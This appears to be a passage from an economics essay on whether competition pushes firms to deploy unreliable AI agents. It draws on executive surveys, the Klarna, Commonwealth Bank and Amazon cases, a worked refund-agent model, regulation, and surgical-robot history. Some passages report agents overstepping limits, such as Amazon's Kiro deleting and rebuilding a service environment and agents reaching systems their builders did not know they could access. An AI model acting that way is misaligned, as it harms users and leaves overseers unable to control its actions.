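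BCG suggests that boards are hurrying partly because they fear missing out. It reports that directors who were less sure of their knowledge of AI were more likely to think their company was moving too slowly. This evidence is thin because BCG's chart appears to show only the directors who called themselves uncertain, about 2% of the sample, or five or six people.

The survey also can't show whether the boards were wrong. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* points out that some CEOs may resist because their organisations are slow to change, and that faster adoption may be the right strategy in some industries. A board that wants faster adoption might also want more money spent on testing.

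CEOs estimated that 35% of their performance evaluation depended on the returns from AI, while board members put it at 27%. If CEOs overestimate how much their boards reward AI results, they may take risks their boards didn't ask for. But rewarding returns is different from rewarding deployment, since a CEO who approves a refund agent that loses $5 a case lowers the returns. The target encourages carelessness mainly where customers, rather than the company, suffer from the mistakes, or where the losses appear after the evaluation.

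The same is true of CEOs' fears for their jobs. Half of the CEOs in BCG's January survey believed their job stability depended on getting AI right. In Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), 80% said their job would be at risk if AI failed by the end of the year. A CEO can lose a job by falling behind competitors or by approving a system that causes a scandal, so this fear could raise their standard for approving AI as easily as lower it.

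Sellers of AI tend to mention only the danger of waiting. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote in the foreword to the company's 2025 study that leaders who weren't using AI and their own data to move forward were "making a conscious business decision not to compete." Executives at the firms that buy AI can sound less sure. Afonso Eça, a board member at the Portuguese bank BPI, compared companies' position to replacing both of a plane's engines in mid-flight while promising no turbulence. He told IBM that "no one would choose to pilot that plane," but that companies were doing so.

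### Plans that run ahead of confidence

Dataiku's survey shows the most striking gap between trust and plans. The polling firm Harris surveyed 900 CEOs of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, in eight countries, in February 2026. The share who were confident about deploying AI agents at scale had fallen from 41% to 31% in a year, yet 83% planned to deploy agents in full production in 2026. If all the CEOs answered both questions, at least 52% planned to deploy agents without being confident about doing so at scale.

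We would expect this if competition were lowering the standard for deployment, but there are more ordinary explanations. CEOs may lack confidence in their data, staff or budgets, and "full production" could mean a single agent that sorts invoices. Dataiku, which sells software for building and governing AI, doesn't define confidence in its announcement. It also gives no figure for deployment plans a year earlier, so we can't tell whether plans held steady while confidence fell.

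Just over half of the same CEOs require human approval for business-critical decisions, and 34% won't let AI make decisions without it. 65% worried more about investing too much, and 35% about investing too little. This is evidence against a general panic about falling behind, although the question was partly about choosing a supplier before a clear leader had emerged.

Executives' plans for AI are also a poor guide to what happens. In 2024, nearly half of the CEOs in IBM's study expected their AI investments to mainly serve growth by 2026. Only 10% said in 2026 that theirs did, although IBM had changed the question from generative AI to agents. Technology managers report much slower progress than one would expect from Dataiku's 83%. Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* (2026) describes a survey of 4,625 IT leaders by Confluent, a data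 software company. The share running agents in production rose from 29% in 2025 to 32% in 2026.

Confluent also provides some of the better evidence that doubts about reliability hold firms back. Of the IT leaders, 68% named the reliability and unpredictability of language models as an obstacle to expanding the use of agents, and 69% named a lack of skills and readiness. Distrust was a less common answer among the European firms that Baumann and colleagues studied, but those firms used little or no AI, and reliability may become a concern only once a firm starts to give AI real work.

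Fortune (2025) reported on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which only 6% fully trusted AI agents to run essential processes from start to finish, but 86% planned to invest more in them. In the same survey, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work. Harvard Business Review's research arm conducted the survey, and Amazon's cloud business and Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored it.

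These managers seem to require different levels of reliability for different tasks. The refund shop would do the same if it let an agent draft replies at 85% reliability but kept it away from large payments. It could then spend more on agents every year without lowering its standards for any task.

### Changes that nobody reviews

What firms let AI do without human review is better evidence than how executives feel about it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys its readers and panel members about whether AI agents' changes can go live after passing automated checks, without a person reviewing them. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that among firms with autonomous agents, the share that allowed this for some changes, or were building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

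The 56% combines firms that already do this with firms that only plan to.

| August 2026 | All 140 respondents | Firms with autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow it for some low-risk agents or changes | 27% | 32% |
| Building towards it within a year | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 35% | 42% |
| Have no autonomous agents | 16% | – |
| Unsure | 2% | 2% |

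Fewer than a third of all respondents had removed human review from any work, and those that did began with low-risk work. Among firms with AI agents, the share expecting to keep human review had more than doubled, from 20% in July to 42%.

So many firms probably didn't change their minds in a month. VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group each time, and the August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases. Plumb points out that the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger number can't explain the whole drop. But use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Companies rarely adopt a testing tool that quickly, which suggests that the two groups came from rather different companies.

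An earlier wave of the same research, which Machine Learning Times republished, covered trust as well as permission. Two-thirds of the firms already let agents' changes go live on automated evaluation alone or were working towards it, but only one in twenty fully trusted such evaluation. At least six in ten were relying, or preparing to rely, on evaluation they didn't fully trust. Half had shipped an agent that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer.

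That is the closest any of these surveys comes to showing that executives approve AI they do not trust. But a firm doesn't need to trust AI fully before deploying it. The refund shop's bar is 90%, and a manager who expects one refund in ten to go wrong would hardly claim full trust. For low-risk changes that engineers can reverse in a minute, even a fairly unreliable test might be good enough. The survey would be more informative if it had recorded how often each firm expected the tests to miss a fault and what it thought a missed fault would cost.

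Other surveys give very different figures for how much freedom agents have. In Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), published the same August, 59.5% of 200 senior leaders in the US and Canada said their organisations already ran agents autonomously in production. Caylent helps companies set up AI on Amazon's cloud. The 98% in the title is the share of leaders who could name some conditions under which they would let agents make changes on their own. That criterion is very easy to meet, and might include a manager who would allow it only with a perfect safety record and a person watching every step.

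All of Caylent's respondents were already working with or exploring agents, but Saeri and colleagues cite US Census Bureau figures showing that 42% of American companies with at least 250 employees used AI of any kind in August 2026. Surveys of firms that are already enthusiastic about AI will miss those whose standards were too high for them to start using it, which are the buyers whose refusal is supposed to put pressure on developers.

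CEOs in IBM's 2026 study estimated that AI makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention, and expected this to reach 48% by 2030. In its announcement, IBM applied these figures only to decisions where a firm can write down consistent rules and limits, such as updating prices, allocating stock and rerouting shipments. Ordinary software probably already made some of these decisions before language models existed, so the 25% doesn't mean that firms have handed a quarter of their decisions to agents.

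### How practitioners limit their agents

People who build agents give more detail than CEOs do, and a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues found that they control their agents closely. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had agents follow a workflow that the team had laid out in advance. In the study's survey, 47% of agents ran for fewer than five steps before a person stepped in, and 74% of teams that described their evaluation methods relied on people to check the output.

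Reliability was also the builders' main concern. When Pan and colleagues asked about priorities, 38% put core technical performance, which includes reliability, first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Since these teams worry about reliability and tightly restrict their agents, they do not seem to have lowered their standards.

The argument that competition will push people out of the process depends partly on how fast customers need an answer. In the refund example, a rival's instant refunds made it too expensive for the shop to keep a reviewer. But 66% of the deployed agents in the survey could take minutes or longer to respond. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had agents that could work in the background, and only five needed responses in real time, including those running voice agents. One background agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment,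 where an answer within the hour may be much faster than the old process. Firms with this kind of work can keep a reviewer without losing customers to a faster rival, at least until rivals make customers expect an immediate answer.

More recent surveys suggest that human checks were still common in 2026. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) reports a study by Dynatrace, a company that sells monitoring software, in which people verified more than two-thirds of agents' decisions. Few organisations built agents that worked with no supervision. When deciding whether to move a project forward, organisations gave most weight to security and privacy, then to the accuracy and reliability of the output.

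The software company Camunda found that 71% of organisations used AI agents, but only 11% of use cases had reached production in the previous year. TechRadar's *Companies confess their agentic AI goals aren't really working out* reports that the organisations blamed a lack of trust. Camunda sells software for coordinating automated work and recommends this kind of software as the remedy, so it has an interest in describing caution as a problem. Still, a firm that keeps most of its agents out of production because it doesn't trust them is doing what the market check requires.

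By October 2026, engineers relied heavily on agents for some jobs. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) describes a survey by Splunk, another seller of monitoring software, of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals. Sixty-two per cent frequently used agents to work out why a system had failed. Writing new code was the least common job for agents, and about a quarter of respondents never used them for it. This makes sense because an engineer can check a diagnosis before acting on it, while bad code can break a live system.

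However, more than half of the respondents had no way to measure whether the agents' diagnoses were right. A firm can therefore set a sensible standard for its agent and still not know whether the agent meets it. It may find out only if engineers double-check the agent's reasoning, and they have less reason to keep doing that once the agent has been right for a few months.

### Limits that may not work

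Tight limits justify a lower reliability threshold only if they work, and many technology executives doubt that theirs are keeping up with adoption. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 technology executives from early 2026. In it, 77% said AI adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it, and only 11% felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected to deploy within a year. Meanwhile, 80% had orders from the CEO to transform the business.

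The pressure in this survey comes from inside the firm, and IBM didn't ask whether fear of rivals caused it. IBM also recommends replacing manual approval with controls built into the technology, which it can help firms build. But the survey does show how firms can end up using AI that hasn't met anyone's standard. More than two-thirds of the executives said that business units bypass the IT department to adopt AI. In Dataiku's survey, 96% of CEOs believed their employees were using generative AI tools without approval. When a sales team starts using an agent on its own, nobody responsible for the risk has checked whether the agent meets the firm's standard, so the firm hasn't decided to lower that standard.

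The organisations in IBM's survey had an average of 54 incidents involving AI agents in the previous year, about nine of which took more than four hours to contain. We can't say whether 54 is a lot without knowing how many tasks the agents handled, but it means safeguards regularly failed to prevent incidents.

The people closest to the systems are more worried than their managers. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and found that 64% said their organisation had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared. Among engineers, the figure was 75%. If the engineers' figure covers all 165 builders in the sample, only about 45% of the senior leaders said the same. Surveys of executives may therefore make deployment look more careful than it is.

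Monte Carlo sells tools for monitoring AI, so it has an interest in finding teams unprepared, and few teams feel "fully prepared" for any large software launch. The answers to its more specific questions are stronger evidence. Of the builders who had deployed quickly, 63% had found an agent using data or systems they didn't know it could reach, and 36% couldn't switch off or reverse a failing agent within minutes.

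Suppose the refund shop sets a $50 limit on payments and expects it to cut the average cost of a mistake from $90 to $40. The shop would then break even with an agent that is right 80% of the time, so it deploys one that is right 85% of the time and expects to gain $2.50 a case. But the agent can also issue refunds through an older payment system that the limit doesn't cover, and half of its mistakes happen there. The average mistake therefore costs $65, which raises the break-even rate to 87%, and the shop loses $1.25 a case. The manager never agreed to accept more failures, and would truthfully say in a survey that the agent works under strict limits.

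## Whether failures cost firms enough to raise the bar again

A shop that discovers its limits don't work can tighten them, bring back reviewers or switch the agent off. If enough firms do this after deploying too early, the market check works again, but later than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. For that to happen, mistakes have to harm the firm itself, and the firm has to notice. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Amazon have each had to explain publicly what went wrong after they deployed AI.

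### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company and bank, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. According to Klarna (2024), the assistant handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. OpenAI published the same figures on its website, so the launch was good advertising for OpenAI too.

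In Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a 2024 interview, Siemiatkowski said Klarna's bar was that customers had to be at least as satisfied with the AI assistant as with a human agent. Part of the testing happened by accident, when a bug left a few thousand customers unaware that they were talking to AI. Staff read the transcripts and thought the assistant had done well.

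Siemiatkowski wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "guinea pig", so that it would always get to try the newest products, and considered the assistant's design a fairly important strategic advantage. Sequoia, which had invested in both companies, wrote that Klarna had moved before its competitors. These statements are evidence that Klarna wanted to be first, but not that it feared losing customers to a rival or accepted a worse assistant to launch sooner.

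In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the company had started recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. It began with two freelance agents, and Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left.

Sources disagree about how bad the service had become. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction. They could both be right, because average satisfaction can hold steady while it falls for some questions. Suppose 80% of questions are simple, and faster answers raise satisfaction with those from 80 to 85 out of 100. Satisfaction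 with the difficult 20% could then fall from 80 to 60 without changing the overall score. A firm that checked only the average would think its assistant had met the bar.

The failures mostly hurt customers with difficult questions, and there is little sign of that harm in Klarna's accounts. Klarna said that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Revenue was up 26% in a year and active users were up 32%. Klarna (2026) reported that active consumers grew by only 7% in the third quarter of 2026, but the slowdown could have many causes.

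Klarna now uses AI for basic questions and human agents for customers who want to talk to a person. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some of these agents are enthusiastic customers who work part-time. Siemiatkowski again said that the company had focused too much on cost. Leggett suspects that this focus had something to do with Klarna's preparations to go public, since savings look good to investors. If so, the pressure came from investors rather than rivals.

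In November 2026, Klarna announced an assistant that will find products and buy them for customers (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). A wrong purchase can harm a customer more than a generic answer does. Klarna seems to have learned which customer-service questions suit AI, but it doesn't seem to have become slower to give AI new work.

### Commonwealth Bank's reversed job cuts

Commonwealth Bank put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line in June 2025. The bot finds out what callers want and passes them to a specialist if necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank soon announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because the bot had reduced the number of calls.

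But staff saw calls increasing, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts. The bank apologised and admitted that its assessment had not considered everything it should have, in a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

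The bank overestimated how much work the voice bot would save, though the bot itself may have worked exactly as intended. In the threshold formula, this is an error in v. Suppose the refund shop expects to save $10 on each correct refund but saves only $4, because many customers phone anyway. Its bar should have been 90/94, or about 0.96, instead of 0.90. A shop that dismissed its staff based on the $10 estimate would have deployed too early, even if it had measured the agent's reliability perfectly.

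Much of the harm fell on the workers. AAP's *Bank admits mistake over worker who lost job to AI* reports on Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years and spent the last few teaching its chatbot how to answer customers. The bank paid for overtime and was somewhat embarrassed, but a union and a tribunal case forced it to reverse its decision, and there is no sign that it was losing customers. Reversing the decision within weeks also helped, because the bank could still offer people their old jobs.

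Neither side's account suggests that fear of other banks caused the cuts. The chief executive later wrote in *The AI future Australia chooses to build* (Comyn, 2026) that the bigger mistake would be to "let caution become delay", but the concern was that the bank and the country would miss out on skills and growth.

The reversal doesn't seem to have slowed the bank for long. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reported in July 2026 that hundreds of outsourced workers who answered the bank's online chats had lost their jobs as AI took over more of the work. By then the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without human help. The cuts could be a sound response to a better chatbot, but the nine in ten figure doesn't establish that, because it includes any customer who gave up after a wrong answer.

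### Amazon's outages

Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week in March 2026, and in the worst, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the reference to AI had disappeared from the document by the time the engineers met.

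Amazon, however, says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the one that did involve a tool, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

Even by Amazon's account, the AI's mistake went through a person before it reached the website, and that person didn't catch it. Human review lowers the bar only as far as reviewers catch errors. If the refund shop's $2 reviewer catches 40% of mistakes instead of 80%, the bar rises from 0.71 to 0.88.

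An earlier incident caused a similar argument. In December 2025, Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, change a service that helps cloud customers track their costs. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the service's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and stressed that the interruption affected only one service in one region.

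Amazon may be right about the access controls, but it also sells AI tools, so it has a reason to blame something other than Kiro. The explanation matters because engineers who blame Kiro will want a more reliable tool, while those who blame the access controls will restrict what Kiro is allowed to do. Those restrictions reduce the damage from its next mistake, which allows engineers to use a less reliable tool.

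There is no public evidence that fear of competitors led Amazon's engineers to rely on AI too soon. Some of the engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, which the company disputes. When explaining layoffs, Andy Jassy, the chief executive, said Amazon needed to be "lean" and "move fast", but he did not mention rivals or how reliable AI had to be.

Amazon loses sales when its site can't take orders, so it had a strong reason to respond quickly. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules and says only that it updated its guidance. If the Financial Times is right, this is the clearest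 of the three cases in which failures led a firm to demand more before it let AI-assisted work go live.

### What abandoned projects show

Public cases don't show how often firms pull back from AI, and surveys of abandoned AI projects differ widely. Cognizant, an IT services company, surveyed 1,100 leaders of large companies and 100 start-ups. A quarter of the companies had suspended or dropped an AI deployment in 2026, at an average cost of $4 million each, according to ChannelNews' *Etude Cognizant : 25% des projets de déploiement d'IA annulés en 2026*. The headline gives this as a quarter of all projects, but Cognizant counted companies, so one that dropped a single project and kept 20 would be included.

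The Tribune's *Companies pull back on AI as weak workplace collaboration hurts results* reports that 18% of 104 organisations had reversed or abandoned AI projects. Hale (2026) reports in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* that more than half of firms had abandoned projects because of unclear goals.

Some of the most dramatic failure figures include projects that have not ended. According to the headline of Vedomosti's *Бизнес свернул или отложил 9 из 10 проектов по внедрению генеративного ИИ* (2026), Russian businesses had wound down or postponed nine in ten generative AI projects. In the underlying survey of about 50 large companies, 7–10% of the pilots launched in 2025 had reached full deployment by early 2026. The rest included pilots still under way and projects that companies had changed or closed. The head of one Russian AI company considered the deployment rate normal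 at this stage.

A firm can drop a project for reasons other than stricter standards. The refund shop might switch its agent off because it had overestimated the agent's reliability, even though its bar hasn't changed. It might also drop an agent that is right 99% of the time because customers rarely ask for refunds and the agent costs more to run than it saves. In that case, even a perfect agent wouldn't have been worth having.

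When a firm cancels an AI project, the lost business gives the developer a reason to work on reliability only if a more reliable system would have saved the project.

Most of the reasons firms give concern low value or poor preparation. Only 32% of the companies in Cognizant's survey could show real productivity gains from AI. Cognizant's director for southern Europe said projects fail because of data, infrastructure or unclear measures of success, not because the model is bad. Cognizant sells help with those things, so it has a commercial reason to blame them rather than the model. Vedomosti mentions companies that chose projects for publicity instead of practical use.

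Two surveys fit the idea of strict buyers better. The organisations in the Tribune's report cited severe quality problems and employees who didn't take to the tools. TechRadar lists business risk (84%), lack of transparency (80%) and compliance (66%) as the main hurdles in Camunda's survey on AI agents. A more reliable agent would presumably lower the business risk, but it might do little about the other two.

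In a 2026 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 57% of organisations said they had deployed AI mainly because their competitors had. ITPro's *AI adoption projects keep failing* reports that 78% had seen AI projects fail or get stuck at the pilot stage, and that 83% planned to spend more. If these percentages all refer to the same organisations, at least 35% had followed their competitors and had a project fail or stall, and at least 61% planned to spend more despite a failed or stalled project.

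This is better evidence of competitive pressure than anything in the three cases, but as usual it doesn't show whether firms follow a competitor because they fear it or because they are learning from it. A careful firm may also run a pilot that fails, and learn from it that an agent isn't good enough. The failures have clearly not caused a general retreat. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

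### Who pays in law and contract

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. Ivanova counts the case among the "memorable flubs" of firms that adopted technology before asking questions about it. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a firm that is responsible for what its employees tell customers will probably be responsible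 for what its chatbot tells them too.

Winning such a case is harder than it sounds. Moffatt waited more than a year for a decision that required Air Canada to pay less than $1,000. Most people wouldn't bother. Suppose the refund shop's agent gives customers an old returns address, and each customer who uses it loses a parcel worth $90. If one in ten pursues a claim, and each claim costs the shop $90 in compensation and $90 in staff time, the mistake costs the shop an average of $18 per lost parcel, a fifth of the loss for which it is legally responsible.

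Regulators can act without waiting for a customer to sue. The European Union's AI Act places duties on firms that deploy "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These firms must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must stop using the system and report it. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

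When the EU passed the Act in 2024, it set August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The delay wouldn't affect the refund shop, because ordinary customer service isn't on the high-risk list. Call sorting and software engineering aren't on it either, so these duties wouldn't have covered the failures at Klarna, Commonwealth Bank or Amazon even if all three had been subject to EU law. A more general duty, to make sure staff who use AI understand it well enough, took effect in February 2025.

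Banks have faced stricter expectations for much longer. In 2011 US bank supervisors issued guidance on the statistical models that banks use to set prices, measure risk and approve loans. They told banks to have models tested by people who hadn't built them, to keep checking the results against actual outcomes, and to do the same for models bought from outside. Britain's bank supervisor published similar principles in 2023.

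Rules like these make the bank find out how often its model is wrong, without changing what a mistake costs. But supervisors wrote the 2011 guidance for models that produce numbers, and it fits a credit-scoring model much better than a chatbot that explains the bank's fees.

Contracts usually leave the loss with the firm that adopted the AI. Software suppliers commonly limit what they owe a customer to about a year's fees and refuse to cover lost profits. Suppose the shop handles 12,000 refunds a year and pays the developer $0.50 for each, or $6,000 in total. A fault in the model then causes 500 mistakes that cost the shop $90 each. The shop loses $45,000 but can recover at most $6,000, and only if it can show that the developer was at fault.

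This helps the market check in one respect, because a firm that can't pass its losses back to the developer has more reason to be careful about what it buys. But it also means the failure hurts the developer mainly through lost sales, and not at all if the shop keeps the agent.

### When the firm bears half the loss

Who pays matters more when rivals are taking business. A shop that bears only half of the $90 loss from each mistake (L = 45) has a bar of 0.82 when waiting costs nothing. If waiting costs it $20 a case, its bar is

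r* = (45 − 20) / (10 + 45) = 0.45

The shop would now deploy an agent that gets more refunds wrong than right.

| What the shop pays per mistake | Bar when waiting costs nothing | Bar when waiting costs $20 a case |
|---|---|---|
| All of it ($90) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Half ($45) | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| A fifth ($18) | 0.64 | Below zero |

Fear of rivals triples the failure rate the shop will tolerate, and passing half the loss to customers multiplies that higher rate by a further 1.8, to about 55%. An economist who studied either effect alone would badly underestimate how far the bar can fall.

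An agent that is right 46% of the time would earn the shop $460 on 100 refunds and cost it $2,430, a net loss of $1,970. Waiting would cost more, $2,000, so the shop deploys the agent. The shop's customers lose another $2,430.

In the bottom row, even an agent that is always wrong would be cheaper for the shop than waiting. Nobody would deploy such an agent, partly because it couldn't win back any customers. But the result shows that reliability stops mattering to the shop once a mistake costs it less than a case lost to a rival, because the formula then gives no minimum reliability.

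Making the shop pay for all the harm therefore raises the bar by 25 points when waiting loses it $20 a case to rivals, compared with 8 points when waiting costs nothing. But even with that increase, the bar in the competitive market reaches only 0.70. Getting it back to 0.90 takes a loss of $290 per mistake, more than three times the harm, so a court or regulator would have to add a penalty or customers would have to leave.

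### Failures that teach slowly

This assumes that firms find out about their mistakes. Amazon responded to its outages within days, Commonwealth Bank withdrew its job cuts within weeks, and Klarna took about 15 months to admit that its service had got worse. Three cases prove very little, but the order makes sense because the first two failures were easier to notice. Amazon's customers couldn't buy anything and the bank's staff could hear the phones ringing, while a Klarna customer who got a poor answer might have left annoyed without telling the company.

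Firms don't always act quickly when they see an AI system fail. McDonald's tested one for taking drive-through orders that, Ivanova reports, made mistakes such as trying to add bacon to ice cream. The company continued the trial for three years before ending it. It may reasonably have hoped that the system would improve, and a wrong order costs little to correct.

Some failures even look like savings. When a refund agent pays someone who isn't entitled to a refund, the shop can find the missing money in its accounts. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop keeps money it owes and learns of the mistake only if the customer complains. A manager who adjusts the agent in response to visible losses will make it refuse more people, so the accounts will improve even though customers are treated worse.

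The harm may also arrive long after the decision that caused it. In discussing Klarna, Leggett warned that customers who get poor service will leave "at some point". If they leave a year later, the firm will have trouble telling whether they left because of the AI agent, the prices or a rival's new app.

Rare disasters are the hardest to learn from. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a month with an agent that is right 97% of the time. If each correct refund earns the shop $10 and each mistake costs it $90, the agent appears to earn $7 a case, or $84,000 a year. But about once in 20,000 cases, or once every 20 months, it also exposes customers' bank details, which costs the shop $400,000. That averages $20 a case, so the agent actually loses $13 a case.

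The shop has a 55% chance of getting through the first year without a leak. Its manager would then have good reason to trust the agent with more. To be 95% sure that leaks happen less than once in 20,000 cases, the shop would need to handle about 60,000 refunds without one, which would take five years. It will almost certainly have replaced the model by then and had to start counting again.

Five shops of that size could gather the same evidence in a year if they used the same agent and told each other about every leak. But each would have to admit its failures to its rivals.

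## What happened when firms raced to adopt earlier technologies

Firms have not used AI agents long enough to learn much about rare or slow failures, but older technologies have longer records. Hospitals bought surgical robots before anyone knew how patients would fare in the long run, a stockbroker put faulty trading code into live use, and large companies spent heavily on whatever software was in fashion. But hospitals put off buying electronic record systems for years.

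### Surgical robots

Surgeons steer a surgical robot's mechanical arms from a console. US hospitals had almost 800 da Vinci robots, the leading make, in 2007 and around 1,400 in 2009, according to *New Technology and Health Care Costs* (Barbash and Glied, 2010). Each robot cost between $1 million and $2.5 million, and a surgeon needed 150 to 250 operations to become adept with it. Nobody had run a large randomised trial of robotic surgery. The existing evidence suggested that men recovered sooner from robotic prostate surgery than from open surgery, but were no less likely to become incontinent or impotent.

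Many of the early buyers were teaching hospitals, which could have produced better evidence. *Teaching hospitals and the disconnect between technology adoption and comparative effectiveness research* reports that 45.5% of major teaching hospitals bought a surgical robot in the early years, against 8% of non-teaching hospitals. Yet by 2008 researchers had published only 24 studies comparing robotic prostate surgery with conventional methods, and only ten had more than minimal statistical power.

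Barbash and Glied thought hospitals bought robots partly because they compete for surgeons and patients. Li, Gail and colleagues tested this in *Are hospitals “keeping up with the Joneses”?* (2014), using data on 554 hospitals in seven states from 2001 to 2008. After adjusting for each hospital's size, teaching status, location and number of operations, they found that a hospital's odds of buying a robot were 1.71 times as high if the nearest hospital already had one. That would raise a 5% chance of buying a robot to about 8%. The 1.71 estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.07 to 2.72.

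Neighbouring hospitals may also learn from each other or deal with the same salesperson, so this result has the same ambiguity as firms' response to domestic rivals in the European AI experiment. The evidence that hospitals lost patients by waiting is better. *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation* (Horn, Sacarny and Zhou, 2022) found that a hospital attracted more prostate cancer patients after it bought a robot. The number of patients in the market rose by less, which suggests that some of the hospital's new patients came from rivals. In England, 15 of 65 prostate surgery centres have closed since 2010. *Simulating the impact of centralization of prostate cancer surgery services* attributes the closures to regional coordination as well as to patient choice and hospital competition, which robots partly drove.

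Suppose a hospital does 100 prostate operations a year and earns $8,000 on each. Barbash and Glied estimated that a robot added about $3,200 to the cost of an average operation, and Medicare and most private insurers paid nothing extra for it directly. If no rival has a robot, buying one cuts the hospital's earnings from $800,000 to $480,000, and it needs at least 67 more patients a year to make up the difference. If a rival's robot would otherwise take half the hospital's patients, the hospital earns $400,000 without a robot and $480,000 with one that keeps them all. Buying the robot is then the more profitable choice, whether or not it is any better for patients.

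Fear of rivals may better explain why hospitals buy surgical robots than how much they use them. OR Manager (2016) describes a Columbia University study of nearly 222,000 patients at 1,370 hospitals. Among hospitals that already did robotic surgery, the study found no link between competition and how much they used the robots.

Hospitals that bought robots without proof took a risk, but buying early wasn't always a mistake. Horn and colleagues found that the extra patients were relatively young and healthy, which doesn't fit the worry that hospitals were operating on people with little to gain. For kidney cancer, robots gave more patients access to an operation that removes only part of the kidney, and USC Schaeffer Center's *Robot-assisted surgery for kidney cancer increased access to a procedure* puts the benefits at five times the costs.

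### An operation that looked safer

Surgeons treat early cervical cancer with a radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb and the tissue around it. By 2017 about 75% of these operations in the US were minimally invasive, done through small cuts with a robot or hand-held instruments (laparoscopy). In *Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer* (2018), Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues randomly assigned 631 women to minimally invasive or open surgery. After four and a half years, 86.0% of the minimally invasive group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 96.5% of the open surgery group. Three-year survival was 93.8% against 99.0%.

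The trial doesn't show that a race to buy robots killed patients. Only 15.6% of the minimally invasive operations, at most 50, used a robot, and a hospital can do laparoscopy without buying one. NEJM Journal Watch reports similar results for robotic surgery and laparoscopy, but 50 patients are too few to establish that the two are equally safe. *Beyond LACC* (Ferrero, Barra and Vellone, 2026) reports that a trial of robotic surgery alone should have results by 2030. No study has examined whether hospitals took up this operation because of their rivals. In an interview with Ong, published as *Ramirez*, the trial's leader, Pedro Ramirez, blamed a bias among both patients and doctors. Some women had refused to join the trial's open surgery group because their doctors had told them the newer operation was better.

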